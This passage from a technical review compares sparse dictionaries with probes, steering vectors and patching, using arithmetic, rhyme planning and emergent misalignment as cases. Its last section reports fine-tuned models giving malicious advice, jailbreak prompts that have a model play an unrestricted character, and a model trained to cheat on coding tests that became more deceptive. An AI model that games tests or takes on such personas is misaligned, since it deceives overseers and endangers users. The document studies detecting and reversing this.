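Addition is a better-documented case, because several groups studied the same ability within a year. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues used a CLT, a dictionary method, to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They found two paths that together give 95. One works with rough sizes, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get a sum in the low nineties. The other handles only the last digits, where a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5".

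Zhou, Fu and colleagues had described much the same split nine months earlier in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They looked for repeating patterns in how activations change as numbers increase. MLP layers mainly used slowly repeating patterns to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers mainly used quickly repeating ones to compute remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

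In October 2024, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues published *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied how single neurons contribute to arithmetic, mainly in Llama 3 8B. They used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic, then examined how MLP neurons responded across many pairs of numbers. They found neurons that act as simple rules. One might be active when the result falls within a certain range, another when an operand has a particular remainder, and each raises the probability of the answers that fit. Around 1.5% of the neurons in a layer were enough to account for most of the model's performance. No single neuron does the addition, and the model reaches the correct answer because many of these neurons raise its probability at once.

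Kantamneni and Tegmark then gave the numbers a geometry in February 2025, a month before the CLT result. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, they fitted the activation for a number a with

h(a) ≈ C·[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with one cosine and sine for each T in {2, 5, 10, 100}

The fitted matrix C takes nine inputs, one for the size of the number and eight for its position on four circles. Together, the inputs trace a helix. The fitted values were patched into GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B to check that the models use them.

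The link to the two CLT paths is easiest to see on the circle with T = 10, where a full turn is ten steps of 36 degrees each. The number 36 is at 6 steps, or 216 degrees, and 59 is at 9 steps, or 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, or 5 steps, so the sum ends in 5. If the sum is estimated at 92, the nearest candidates are 85 and 95, and 95 is closer. An estimate that is off by less than 5 always picks the right candidate.

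The concept was therefore known before the dictionary found it, but the mechanism is less settled. The helix account suggests that a model gets the last digit by adding angles, while the CLT account suggests that it looks up pairs of digits. The groups studied different models, so both accounts could be right. They could also be two descriptions of the same computation.

The dictionary did reveal something that the arithmetic studies had not looked for. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the "6 plus 9" latent is active. One was a list of journal citations, where the model had to work out the year of publication from the volume number. Researchers can't find this by giving a model only sums. Arithmetic also suits targeted methods unusually well, because every prompt comes with its own labels, which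 is true of few other abilities.

### Labels as the standard for dictionaries

For the indirect-object task, researchers reversed the comparison and used a labelled method to check the dictionary's findings. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. In 2022, Wang and colleagues worked out by hand, largely through patching, how GPT-2 small does this. Some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where, and others then copy the remaining name to the output.

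Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, took three attributes from this circuit: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John), and which of them comes first. For each value of each attribute they computed a vector, for instance

u(object = Mary) = (mean of x over prompts where the object is Mary) − (mean of x over all prompts)

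This is a difference of means with the whole dataset as the contrast. Adding the three relevant vectors to the overall mean approximates any activation, so the set works as a small dictionary whose entries have known meanings. Changing Mary to Anna is simple arithmetic:

x′ = x − u(object = Mary) + u(object = Anna)

They counted an edit as accurate if the model then predicted the same next token as it did with the activation from a sentence that really contained Anna.

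For a fair comparison, the SAEs also had to make each edit by changing two latents. Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because overwriting all of it would pass the accuracy test without separating the attributes. Basic SAEs edited much worse than the labelled vectors. TopK SAEs, and to a lesser extent another recent design, nearly matched the labelled vectors, especially when an algorithm chose the best latents for each edit regardless of their meaning.

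But those SAEs were trained only on indirect-object sentences. Basic SAEs trained on general web text were even worse at editing, and their reconstructions preserved less of the model's ability to do the task. The best dictionary result therefore depended on someone choosing the task beforehand. The labelled vectors also relied on prior knowledge of the task. Makelov and colleagues call the choice of attributes crucial, and they took theirs from a circuit that had already been worked out.

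### How far labelled directions and latents overlap

When the concept is simple, a labelled direction often matches a single latent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) fitted a logistic probe for the first letter of a word and compared it with the encoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE. In most cases one latent clearly stood out, and choosing latents by classification accuracy gave nearly identical results. However, a latent for words beginning with S can fail to activate on a particular S-word because a more specific latent activates instead, which is the "absorption" of the title. A latent can therefore closely match the probe's direction and still miss some of the words it should detect.

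Refusal splits into more components. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) used an SAE with 32,768 latents, 50 of them active at a time, to decompose a refusal direction. The closest latents covered aspects of tone: hedging, official language, politeness, the first person and apology. Only one, for the standard opening words of a refusal, writes the token that carries the causal effect. The labelled direction came first, and the SAE showed what it contained. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SAEs for a similar purpose. It ranks latents with an adapted version of Ferrando and colleagues' separation score to find which ones different categories of refusal share.

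Sometimes no single latent matches the property a labelled probe finds. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted large errors in a particle's reconstructed direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the researchers' tests for the same property. The probe was bound to do better than one latent because it had the labels and could combine all 256 dimensions. Still, someone reading through the latents one by one would have missed the property.

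Labels can also define a concept that is then built from SAE latents. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) finds a truth direction by training a sparse logistic classifier on those latents, using claims labelled true or false.

All these overlaps depend on the particular dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. The average cosine between matched latents was lower for larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. A poor match may therefore be specific to one training run, so a researcher should try a second SAE before concluding that the dictionary lacks the concept. High cosines between latents are more dependable. When *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two SAEs for GPT-2, decoder cosines above 0.5 explained 87% of the variation in how similarly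 two latents were active.

### What a rediscovery is worth

Finding a known concept again is good evidence for a method, and if an SAE does this without labels, researchers have more reason to take its unfamiliar latents seriously. Gao and colleagues tested SAEs this way with 61 yes-or-no tasks on properties that a good SAE ought to capture, such as sentiment. For each task, they fitted a one-input logistic classifier to every latent and kept the best score. On GPT-2 small, SAE latents did substantially better than single dimensions of the residual stream. The scores of the GPT-4 SAEs improved over training, although training used no labels.

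How much we can infer about unfamiliar concepts from success on known ones depends on how similar the two are. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, and sentiment is among the most common concepts. Success on the concepts researchers thought of first may therefore be weak evidence of success on a rare one that nobody has thought of.

Probes had years to find sentiment and truth before anyone could train a good SAE on a large model. Eight months before *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the same team was still working on a one-layer transformer. An earlier probing paper therefore shows that researchers could find the concept without a dictionary, but not that a dictionary would have missed it. A fairer test would take a case where a labelled method found something new after a dictionary's labels were public, and check whether someone reading those labels could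 have picked it out.

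## Reproducing rhyme planning with probes, steering vectors and patching

The dictionary result on rhyme planning came first, in March 2025, and researchers with simpler tools followed. Four groups tested the result in open models during 2026. Two used targeted methods, one used transcoders, and one used both.

### The result in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In their CLT, which had 30 million latents, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token between the two lines. The researchers had expected to find no planning, with the model improvising most of the line and choosing a rhyme only at the last word.

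When they then suppressed the latent for "rabbit", the model wrote "habit" much more often, and the words before it changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed both words and injected a latent for "green" from another poem, trying one token position at a time. The injection had an effect only at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the latent for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

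*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) notes that the original study does not report its steering strength and found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems. It also separates the result into three claims: the intervention works at a single position, that position is the newline, and latents there represent the rhyme word before the model writes the line. The first claim alone is weak evidence of planning, since an intervention just before the last word could simply make the model write a different one.

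### Looking ahead before 2025

Earlier studies asked the broader question of whether models prepare for later tokens. Future Lens (Pal et al., 2023) used a model's current activations to decode tokens it had not yet written. Wu et al. (2024) studied pre-caching, in which a model computes something at one token that only becomes useful at a later one.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a later token is not enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can easily predict the later numbers, although the task requires no plan. They therefore set two conditions. In forward planning, a representation at an early token causes the model to write a particular word later on. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write text that leads naturally to that word.

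Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the model can write "is" without representing the city that comes next.

By this standard, the earlier studies lacked causal evidence that a future word influences the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen credit Lindsey and colleagues with the first such evidence and the first study of the mechanism behind rhyming.

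### One vector at the end of the first line

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) replaced the CLT with a difference of means. They chose ten rhyme families, such as the words that rhyme with "light", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They averaged the model's activations over 85 lines per family and kept the other 20 for testing. To steer from one family to another, they multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5, to make up for errors in estimating them. They added the result to the residual stream at one layer and one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. The model then wrote the second line with no further intervention.

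The tests covered 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Steering at the last word worked in all of them, and in most models the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme does without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly anyway. These figures come from the best layer and position for each model and pair of rhyme families, so they may be somewhat too high. The most capable models could be steered with vectors from only a few example lines, or even a single pair.

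Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where it worked slightly less well than at the last word.

The steering position affects what the result means. The model has to rhyme with the last word of the first line. If a vector applied there makes the model treat "wing" as "light", the model should rhyme with "light" even if it doesn't choose a rhyme until the end of the second line. A new rhyme after last-word steering is therefore compatible with improvisation. Changes in the middle of the second line are better evidence of planning.

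Steering Gemma2 9B towards a different rhyme also changed words earlier in the line. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", the model normally continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the two lines differ starting at the third word.

### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

To measure this across many couplets, Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test. They took a second line the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and removed its last word. They then gave the model the rest of the line without the first line, so it had no earlier line to rhyme with. If the model still tends to supply a word from the right rhyme family, the earlier words in the second line must favour that family.

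In every model, this happened more often than chance, as estimated from how often the other rhyme families turned up. Steered lines also led to the new family about as often as unsteered lines led to the original one.

The subject of the poem could explain part of the first result. A line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness, and so is the next line, which makes "light" a natural last word whether or not the model planned it. The steered lines help check this because the first line stays the same and only the target rhyme changes. They don't completely rule it out, because a vector averaged over "night", "light" and "bright" may carry some of their shared meaning as well as their sound.

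Maar and colleagues also looked for the parts of Gemma2 9B that carry the rhyme forward. They steered at the newline in layer 27 and stored the outputs of two attention heads, the separate units within an attention module. Then they ran the model without steering and replaced only those two outputs with the stored ones. They measured the difference between the model's scores for the steered continuation and for the ordinary one, and calculated

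share recovered = (patched − unsteered) / (steered − unsteered)

For a first line ending in "reddish brick", the model normally ended the second line with "every trick". Steering towards "-ain" changed the ending to "sun and rain". The score difference was −2.6 without steering, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with the two heads patched. Patching therefore recovered 7.21 of the 8.08-point effect, or 89%. In three other couplets it recovered 59%, 66% and 93%. The sample is small, and the researchers picked points in the line where steering made a large difference. But the experiment identifies, without a dictionary, a plausible route for rhyme information from the end of the first line to the middle of the second.

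The two heads take information from both the newline and the last word. In Gemma3 27B, the researchers blocked all later tokens from attending to one or both of these positions. The model still rhymed and planned well with either position blocked, but not with both. It scored highest on the regeneration test with neither blocked. Maar and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse activations at the last word of the first line, so a second copy of the rhyme may have gone unnoticed in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

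A public dictionary gave similar results for Gemma2 9B. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE is active on words that rhyme with "night" and at the newline after a first line with that rhyme. It is not active at the newline after the second line, when the couplet is over. Subtracting the direction of an "-eep" latent from this latent's direction gave a steering vector that produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts on one prompt. The weights of a linear probe could also change the rhyme. The researchers preferred the difference of means because they had to tune the strength of the other two methods for each case.

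The simple vectors worked much less well for individual words. Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end specifically in "night" or "light", two words from the same rhyme family. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The CLT latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku stood for individual words, so the difference of means reproduced a coarser version of the concept. The researchers suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models.

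### A probe can succeed where the model does not use the information

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) separates two claims that studies of planning often treat as one. A position contains a planning-compatible representation if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word from it much better than from other positions. The position is a causally active planning site if replacing its activation with one from a poem with a different rhyme shifts the model towards the other poem's rhyme. The second claim is stricter because it concerns what the model does with the information.

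For the first claim, Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. Each probe estimated a probability for every token in the vocabulary. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on ordinary text, where it predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. The rhyme word in the couplets also came about eight tokens after the newline on average, but the probes trained on couplets did far better.

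Larger models showed a greater advantage in probe accuracy at the newline over the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the maximum advantage grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the largest models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, had a clear advantage. Taken alone, the probe results would suggest that large models in all three families plan their rhymes at the newline.

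Patching produced a different result. Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". The last words in each pair are close in meaning, so a shift in the output is more likely to reflect the rhyme than the subject. They replaced the activation at one layer and token and sampled 20 completions for each pair.

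In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word in the early layers redirected the rhyme, but the effect fell sharply around layer 30. At the same depth, patching the newline began to redirect the rhyme, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. The 95% confidence interval is wide (48% to 78%) because there were only five pairs. Around layer 30, the model seems to stop relying on the last word and start relying on the newline.

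None of the other 13 models relied on the newline in this way. Even when the researchers patched the newline at every layer, the new rhyme appeared in at most 7% of completions. In Llama-3.1-70B it appeared in 2%, compared with 75% when they patched the last word. This is probably because the newline attends to the last word and collects information about its sound, but later tokens get that information directly from the last word. The probe detects the information at the newline whether or not later tokens use it.

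A probe at the newline therefore reproduces only the claim that the rhyme can be decoded there. It would have scored well in Llama-3.1-70B, even though changing the newline in that model has almost no effect on the rhyme.

Ma and Rui then looked for the attention heads that carry rhyme information to the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, so they ranked heads by how strongly the newline attends to the last word and patched the top ones together. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected the rhyme in 46% of completions.

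A stricter version tested only the path from the last word through these heads. The researchers changed only the last word's activation and recorded each head's output at the newline. Inserting the five heads' recorded outputs into an otherwise unchanged run redirected the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the 63% achieved by replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. With five pairs, the confidence interval for that 90% extends past 100%.

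Steering vectors led to the same conclusion about the three largest models. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the newline produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time across layers 30 to 40. Computing the vectors took 1,000 training prompts, compared with five pairs for patching.

### Six methods that failed in Gemma 2 2B

The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, April 2026) drew the opposite conclusion about simple methods and claimed that CLTs are necessary for observing planning. It used four-line poems that stop just before the final rhyme word. In Gemma 2 2B, six methods failed to make the model write a chosen rhyme word, but CLT steering appeared to succeed. Suppressing latents for the "-out" rhymes and injecting one for "around" raised the probability of "around" from about 5 in 100 million to 0.457.

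Four of the six methods compared also injected CLT latents and differed mainly in how Jacopin selected them. Only the other two, activation patching and a contrastive vector (a difference of means), worked without a dictionary.

The scoring also differed, because the six methods counted as successful only if the target became the most likely next word, while Jacopin judged CLT steering by how much the target's probability rose. According to Jacopin, a rise to 0.48 is a strong effect even though the target is not the most likely word, so the "around" result would also have failed the test applied to the six methods. The CLT procedure also suppressed the natural rhyme, which the six methods did not do.

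A contrastive vector for France and Germany changed the model's answer from "Paris" to "Berlin" with a probability of 39.3%, but the same procedure stayed below 0.5% for each of 20 rhyme groups. The procedure can therefore work. However, Jacopin applied the rhyme vectors at the last token before the rhyme, while Maar and colleagues applied theirs at the end of the previous line.

In July, Jacopin published a revised version with several corrections. The most important is that the first version's "planning site" is the final token of the prompt, whereas the site in Claude 3.5 Haiku is the newline between lines. Jacopin now calls the final token a "commitment site" and states that the paper replicates an effect at a single position, but not at the same position. The claim that CLTs are necessary now covers only the six methods tested, and the revision cites Maar and colleagues on this point.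 Jacopin also dropped the claim to be first and now presents a proposed minimum depth for planning as a hypothesis.

Another correction concerned an exploratory analysis that had read the CLT's latents after the MLP instead of before it, and so reported activity that wasn't there. Jacopin states that none of the steering results depend on this analysis.

### What happens when the model has a whole line to write

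Jacopin's September paper retests the April result on four small models with six CLTs, in seven combinations. In each combination, CLT steering worked at only one position, which was the last token of the prompt in six of them and the token before it in the seventh. Only two combinations, one with Gemma 2 2B and one with Llama 3.2 1B, produced effects large enough to change the text.

When Jacopin injected random latents instead, most also had their largest effect at the last token, where they raised the probability of whichever word they promote, though the effects were far smaller than with the rhyme latents. This helps to explain why that position stands out, since any vector that promotes a word will have the most direct influence just before the model writes one. The "suppressed" latents were already inactive at that token, so suppressing them added a second steering effect rather than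 removing a plan.

Jacopin then cut the prompt off at the newline, so the model had to write the whole line, and steered at the newline. In Gemma 2 2B with the smaller of its two CLTs, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end barely changed. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word and still ends in the original rhyme. Across 8,640 lines from three models, no combination showed a reliable shift to the injected rhyme.

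Poor choices of latents could still have caused this failure, so Jacopin added a test without a dictionary, using pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line. He replaced the activations at the newline of one poem with those from the second poem at every layer, then had the model write the fourth line. The second poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

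The activations at the two newlines differed, with cosine similarities as low as 0.925. So the newline in this small model contains information about the last word, but the model doesn't use it for the rhyme. Ma and Rui found the same thing in much larger models. Jacopin could run the patching test only on Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these prompts.

The September results change how to interpret the April comparison. At the newline in Gemma 2 2B, CLT steering and patching both fail to change the rhyme. At the last token, CLT steering does change the rhyme word, but without engaging any visible plan. The six failures are therefore not evidence that a CLT can reveal planning that patching misses.

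Jacopin also tried contrastive steering in a form attributed to Maar and colleagues, at a fixed layer four-fifths of the way through the model. The share of rhyming lines fell from 60% to 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, and rose by 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B at a slightly lower strength. These results can't be compared directly with those of Maar and colleagues, because Jacopin measured how often the model rhymed at all, while they measured how often it switched to a chosen rhyme family. Maar and colleagues also selected the best layer for each model, and found that last-word steering usually works in the lower layers.

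### Transcoders on Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen returned to sparse dictionaries, using transcoders for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, they traced a circuit that involves little planning. The rhyme has little influence on how the model starts the second line. Near the end of that line, latents that track the approaching line ending cause the model to attend to the end of the first line. Latents for the rhyme sound then become active in the second line and help select the last word.

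To test for forward planning, they multiplied the rhyme latents at the end of the first line by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their normal activity. In the 8B and 14B models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets their condition for planning. Without steering, the best model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one, and had the model complete each while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been leading up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more easily from it than from the original. It produced the rhyme about equally well from either line. They conclude that there is no strong backward planning in these couplets.

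This seems to contradict the regeneration results, which also covered Qwen3 models, but the two tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model could use only the words of the second line. In the Qwen3 test, the first line was still present and the steering was still active, so the model had a direct cue to the rhyme. That cue could easily mask a small contribution from the middle of the line. Together, the results suggest that the middle of the line favours the rhyme somewhat but isn't built around it.

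The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, Qwen3 14B had a latent for a specific word active before the last few tokens, such as "night" before "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen injected latents of this kind into simple children's stories, the models often used the chosen word, and the larger ones sometimes built a whole phrase around it.

The clearest short-range case is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose the article before it writes "accountant". Only the 14B model reliably chose "an" where it was needed. When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the latents for the planned word, the model made more mistakes with "an". Amplifying those latents in cases where a model had failed made it do much better.

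Maar and colleagues obtained a related result in all 23 models using a difference-of-means steering vector. Steering towards an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" changed the article as well as the noun. They also checked whether the grammar might be driving the answer. On one prompt, Gemma3 27B had to say how many of seven keys remained after four were lost. Steering towards the answer "1" made it write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, it never answered "1". The vector must therefore have changed more than the verb, although its average effect across prompts was much weaker.

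### Why the results differ

The table sets out the main interventions on rhyme. The percentages come from different prompts and measures, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Study | Model | Position | Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Newline | CLT latents | Chosen word ends the line in 70% of 25 poems |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word of first line | Difference of means | New rhyme about as common as normal rhyming in most models |
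| Maar and colleagues | Gemma2 9B, Gemma3 27B | Newline | Difference of means | Slightly weaker than at the last word |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Newline | Patching at one layer | New rhyme in up to 63% of lines |
| Ma and Rui | 13 other models, up to 70B | Newline | Patching at all layers | New rhyme in 0% to 7% of lines |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3 8B and 14B | End of first line | Transcoder latents | New rhyme in about 40% of lines |
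| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Newline | Patching at all layers | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without patching |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | Last token before the rhyme | CLT latents | Probability of chosen word rises to 0.48 and 0.85 |

Differences in model and position explain most of the apparent conflict between studies. Studies that tested the same model agree on whether the newline controls the rhyme. Both groups that tested Gemma 3 27B found that it does. The same is true of Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not include, but not of Gemma 2 2B or any of the Llama or Qwen models that Ma and Rui patched.

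Size alone can't explain this pattern, because the newline matters in Gemma2 9B but not in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The model's architecture or training must also play a part. Jacopin treats the failure in small models as a possible limit on how far the original result extends, and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

The choice of intervention matters less than it first appeared. Intervening at the newline in Gemma3 27B redirects the rhyme, whether by difference-of-means steering or activation patching. Neither CLT latents nor patching changes the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. No sparse dictionary has revealed control of the rhyme from the newline in an open model where a fair test of a simpler method failed to find it.

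Activations at the newline can affect the rhyme without containing a full plan for the line. They might only store the sound to be rhymed, which the model uses when it reaches the last word. But steering at the newline in Gemma2 9B also changes words in the middle of the line, which is evidence against this explanation. So is the change in Claude 3.5 Haiku from "like a starving" to "a powerful" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit".

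### Grading the parts

On the scale set out earlier, the parts of the finding receive different grades.

| Part | Outcome with targeted methods | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Earlier studies had asked whether models prepare for later tokens, but not how they plan rhymes | Known before the dictionary in its general form |
| Concept | Vectors and probes capture rhyme families well and individual words less well | Matched with the answer in hand for families, partly matched for words |
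| Place | Steering confirms the newline in two open models, and patching confirms it in one of them | Matched with the answer in hand, in those models |
| Causal role | Steering changes the rhyme reliably and the middle of the line to some extent | Matched with the answer in hand for the rhyme, partly matched for the lead-up |
| Breadth | No outside group has tested Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations | No grade |

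None of the middle three parts qualifies as "matched without the answer", because the replicators took the task and the newline as a planning site from the original paper. But using steering vectors, they also found that the last word of the first line is the more common site, which the CLT study had not examined.

The label "original finding weakened" doesn't apply to any part either. The failures in small Gemma, Qwen and Llama models limit how far the newline result generalises, but the original paper made its claim about one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. That model's weights are private, so only Anthropic could compute a difference of means at the newline and compare the result with the 70% that the CLT latents achieved.

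## Reproducing misalignment features with contrastive prompts

Misalignment features allow a fairer comparison than rhyme planning, because groups with and without sparse dictionaries worked on the same problem, emergent misalignment, at the same time. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

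In May 2025, Arditi and Chen trained SAEs on two open models to look for the latents behind this effect. They stopped when they learned of similar work at OpenAI, and later published their results as *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). OpenAI announced its SAE result on 18 June in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). The same month, Soligo and colleagues published a misalignment direction computed as a difference of means, which the OpenAI paper describes as concurrent work. *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, followed in July.

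The better-known of the two simple methods came last. Two of its authors had already read through lists of misaligned persona latents, and a third, Jack Lindsey, had supervised that work. Only the other method, from Soligo and colleagues, can therefore count as an independent test.

### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI began by showing that insecure code is only one of many triggers. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with wrong answers in each of eight subjects, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A grader model judged each copy's answers to 44 open-ended questions. The misalignment score is the percentage of answers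 that show an intent to harm or control people, or that promote illegal or unethical acts.

Their SAE takes its activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, which has had no chat training, because the team expected the relevant representations to form during pre-training. They then narrowed 2.1 million latents down to ten:

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and computed, for each latent, Δ = (mean activity after fine-tuning) − (mean activity before). They averaged Δ over nine misaligned models.
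2. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.
3. They steered the original model with each of these at one fixed strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
4. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, and used the highest one that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
5. They kept the ten strongest and read the texts on which each is most active.

Each latent's number is its rank in step 1. Latent #10, which the team named the "toxic persona" latent, was the strongest in steering. In web text, it is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. In chats, it is most active on jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its restrictions), especially those that ask the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak activity separates these role-playing prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks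 with an AUROC of 0.93.

Six of the other nine latents have to do with sarcasm. One of them, #89, is active on long passages of deliberately terrible advice. Sarcasm makes sense for a model trained on absurdly bad answers, though it isn't an obvious guess for someone trying to explain why a model talks about enslaving people. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and their latent for sarcasm in fiction was more active.

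The team also investigated why fine-tuning would raise the toxic persona latent. Steering the original model with this latent lowered its prediction error on all the incorrect-advice datasets and raised the error on almost all the correct-advice ones. Turning up the latent is therefore one way for training to fit bad advice. Since the latent also affects answers on other subjects, the misbehaviour spreads to them.

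### Detecting and reversing the misalignment

Adding the direction of latent #10 made the original GPT-4o malicious, in the style of a comic villain. Subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. This removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but less from the one trained on bad legal information.

The rise in this latent also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the team had picked the latent partly for its rise in nine of those models. Two further results are better evidence, since they come from models that played no part in the ranking:

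- When only 5% of the training examples were wrong, the latent was already more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. The score itself rose only when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the examples were wrong.
- A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests also scored zero on the 44 questions, yet it had become more deceptive on other tests. The latent was more active there too.

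The easiest way to reverse the misalignment was more fine-tuning, which requires neither an SAE nor a known direction. About 120 examples of secure code brought the insecure-code model's misalignment score back to almost zero, and a similar number of correct health answers left it at 0.5%.

### A vector made from a description

The persona-vector method starts from a trait that someone can describe in a sentence. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), *Persona Vectors* covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) reused the method and described its steps.

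The researchers write one prompt that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. For evil, the first tells the model to harm and manipulate people, and the second tells it to be harmless. The model then answers 20 questions under five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait. One question asks what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and the evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. A judge model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard those that fail on either. They average the residual stream over the tokens of the remaining answers, and the persona vector v is the difference between the two groups' means.

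The filter matters because a model may ignore the instruction, and its ordinary answers would then dilute the difference.

Researchers use v in several ways. Adding or subtracting it steers the model. They can also use it for monitoring, by computing the projection

m = (x·v) / ‖v‖

where x is the activation at the last token of the prompt. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), m predicts how strongly the coming answer will show the trait. The same calculation can track a model during fine-tuning, or screen training examples before anyone trains on them. So the method covers most of the uses that OpenAI proposed for latent #10, with no dictionary to train.

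Contrastive prompts can also test part of OpenAI's explanation. Wang and colleagues suggested that a model learns many characters during pre-training and that fine-tuning on bad advice amplifies the wrong ones. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors from successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, an open model, and found that usable vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pre-training. These early vectors still steered the finished chat model, even though their cosine similarity with the final vectors was only about 0.3. Vectors with low cosine similarity can therefore have similar effects.

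Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model reads the same answer twice, once after a prompt that calls the speaker reckless and once after one that calls the speaker careful. Because the answer is identical, any difference in activations can come only from how the prompt describes the speaker. He repeated this in four subjects and combined the results into a small set of directions.

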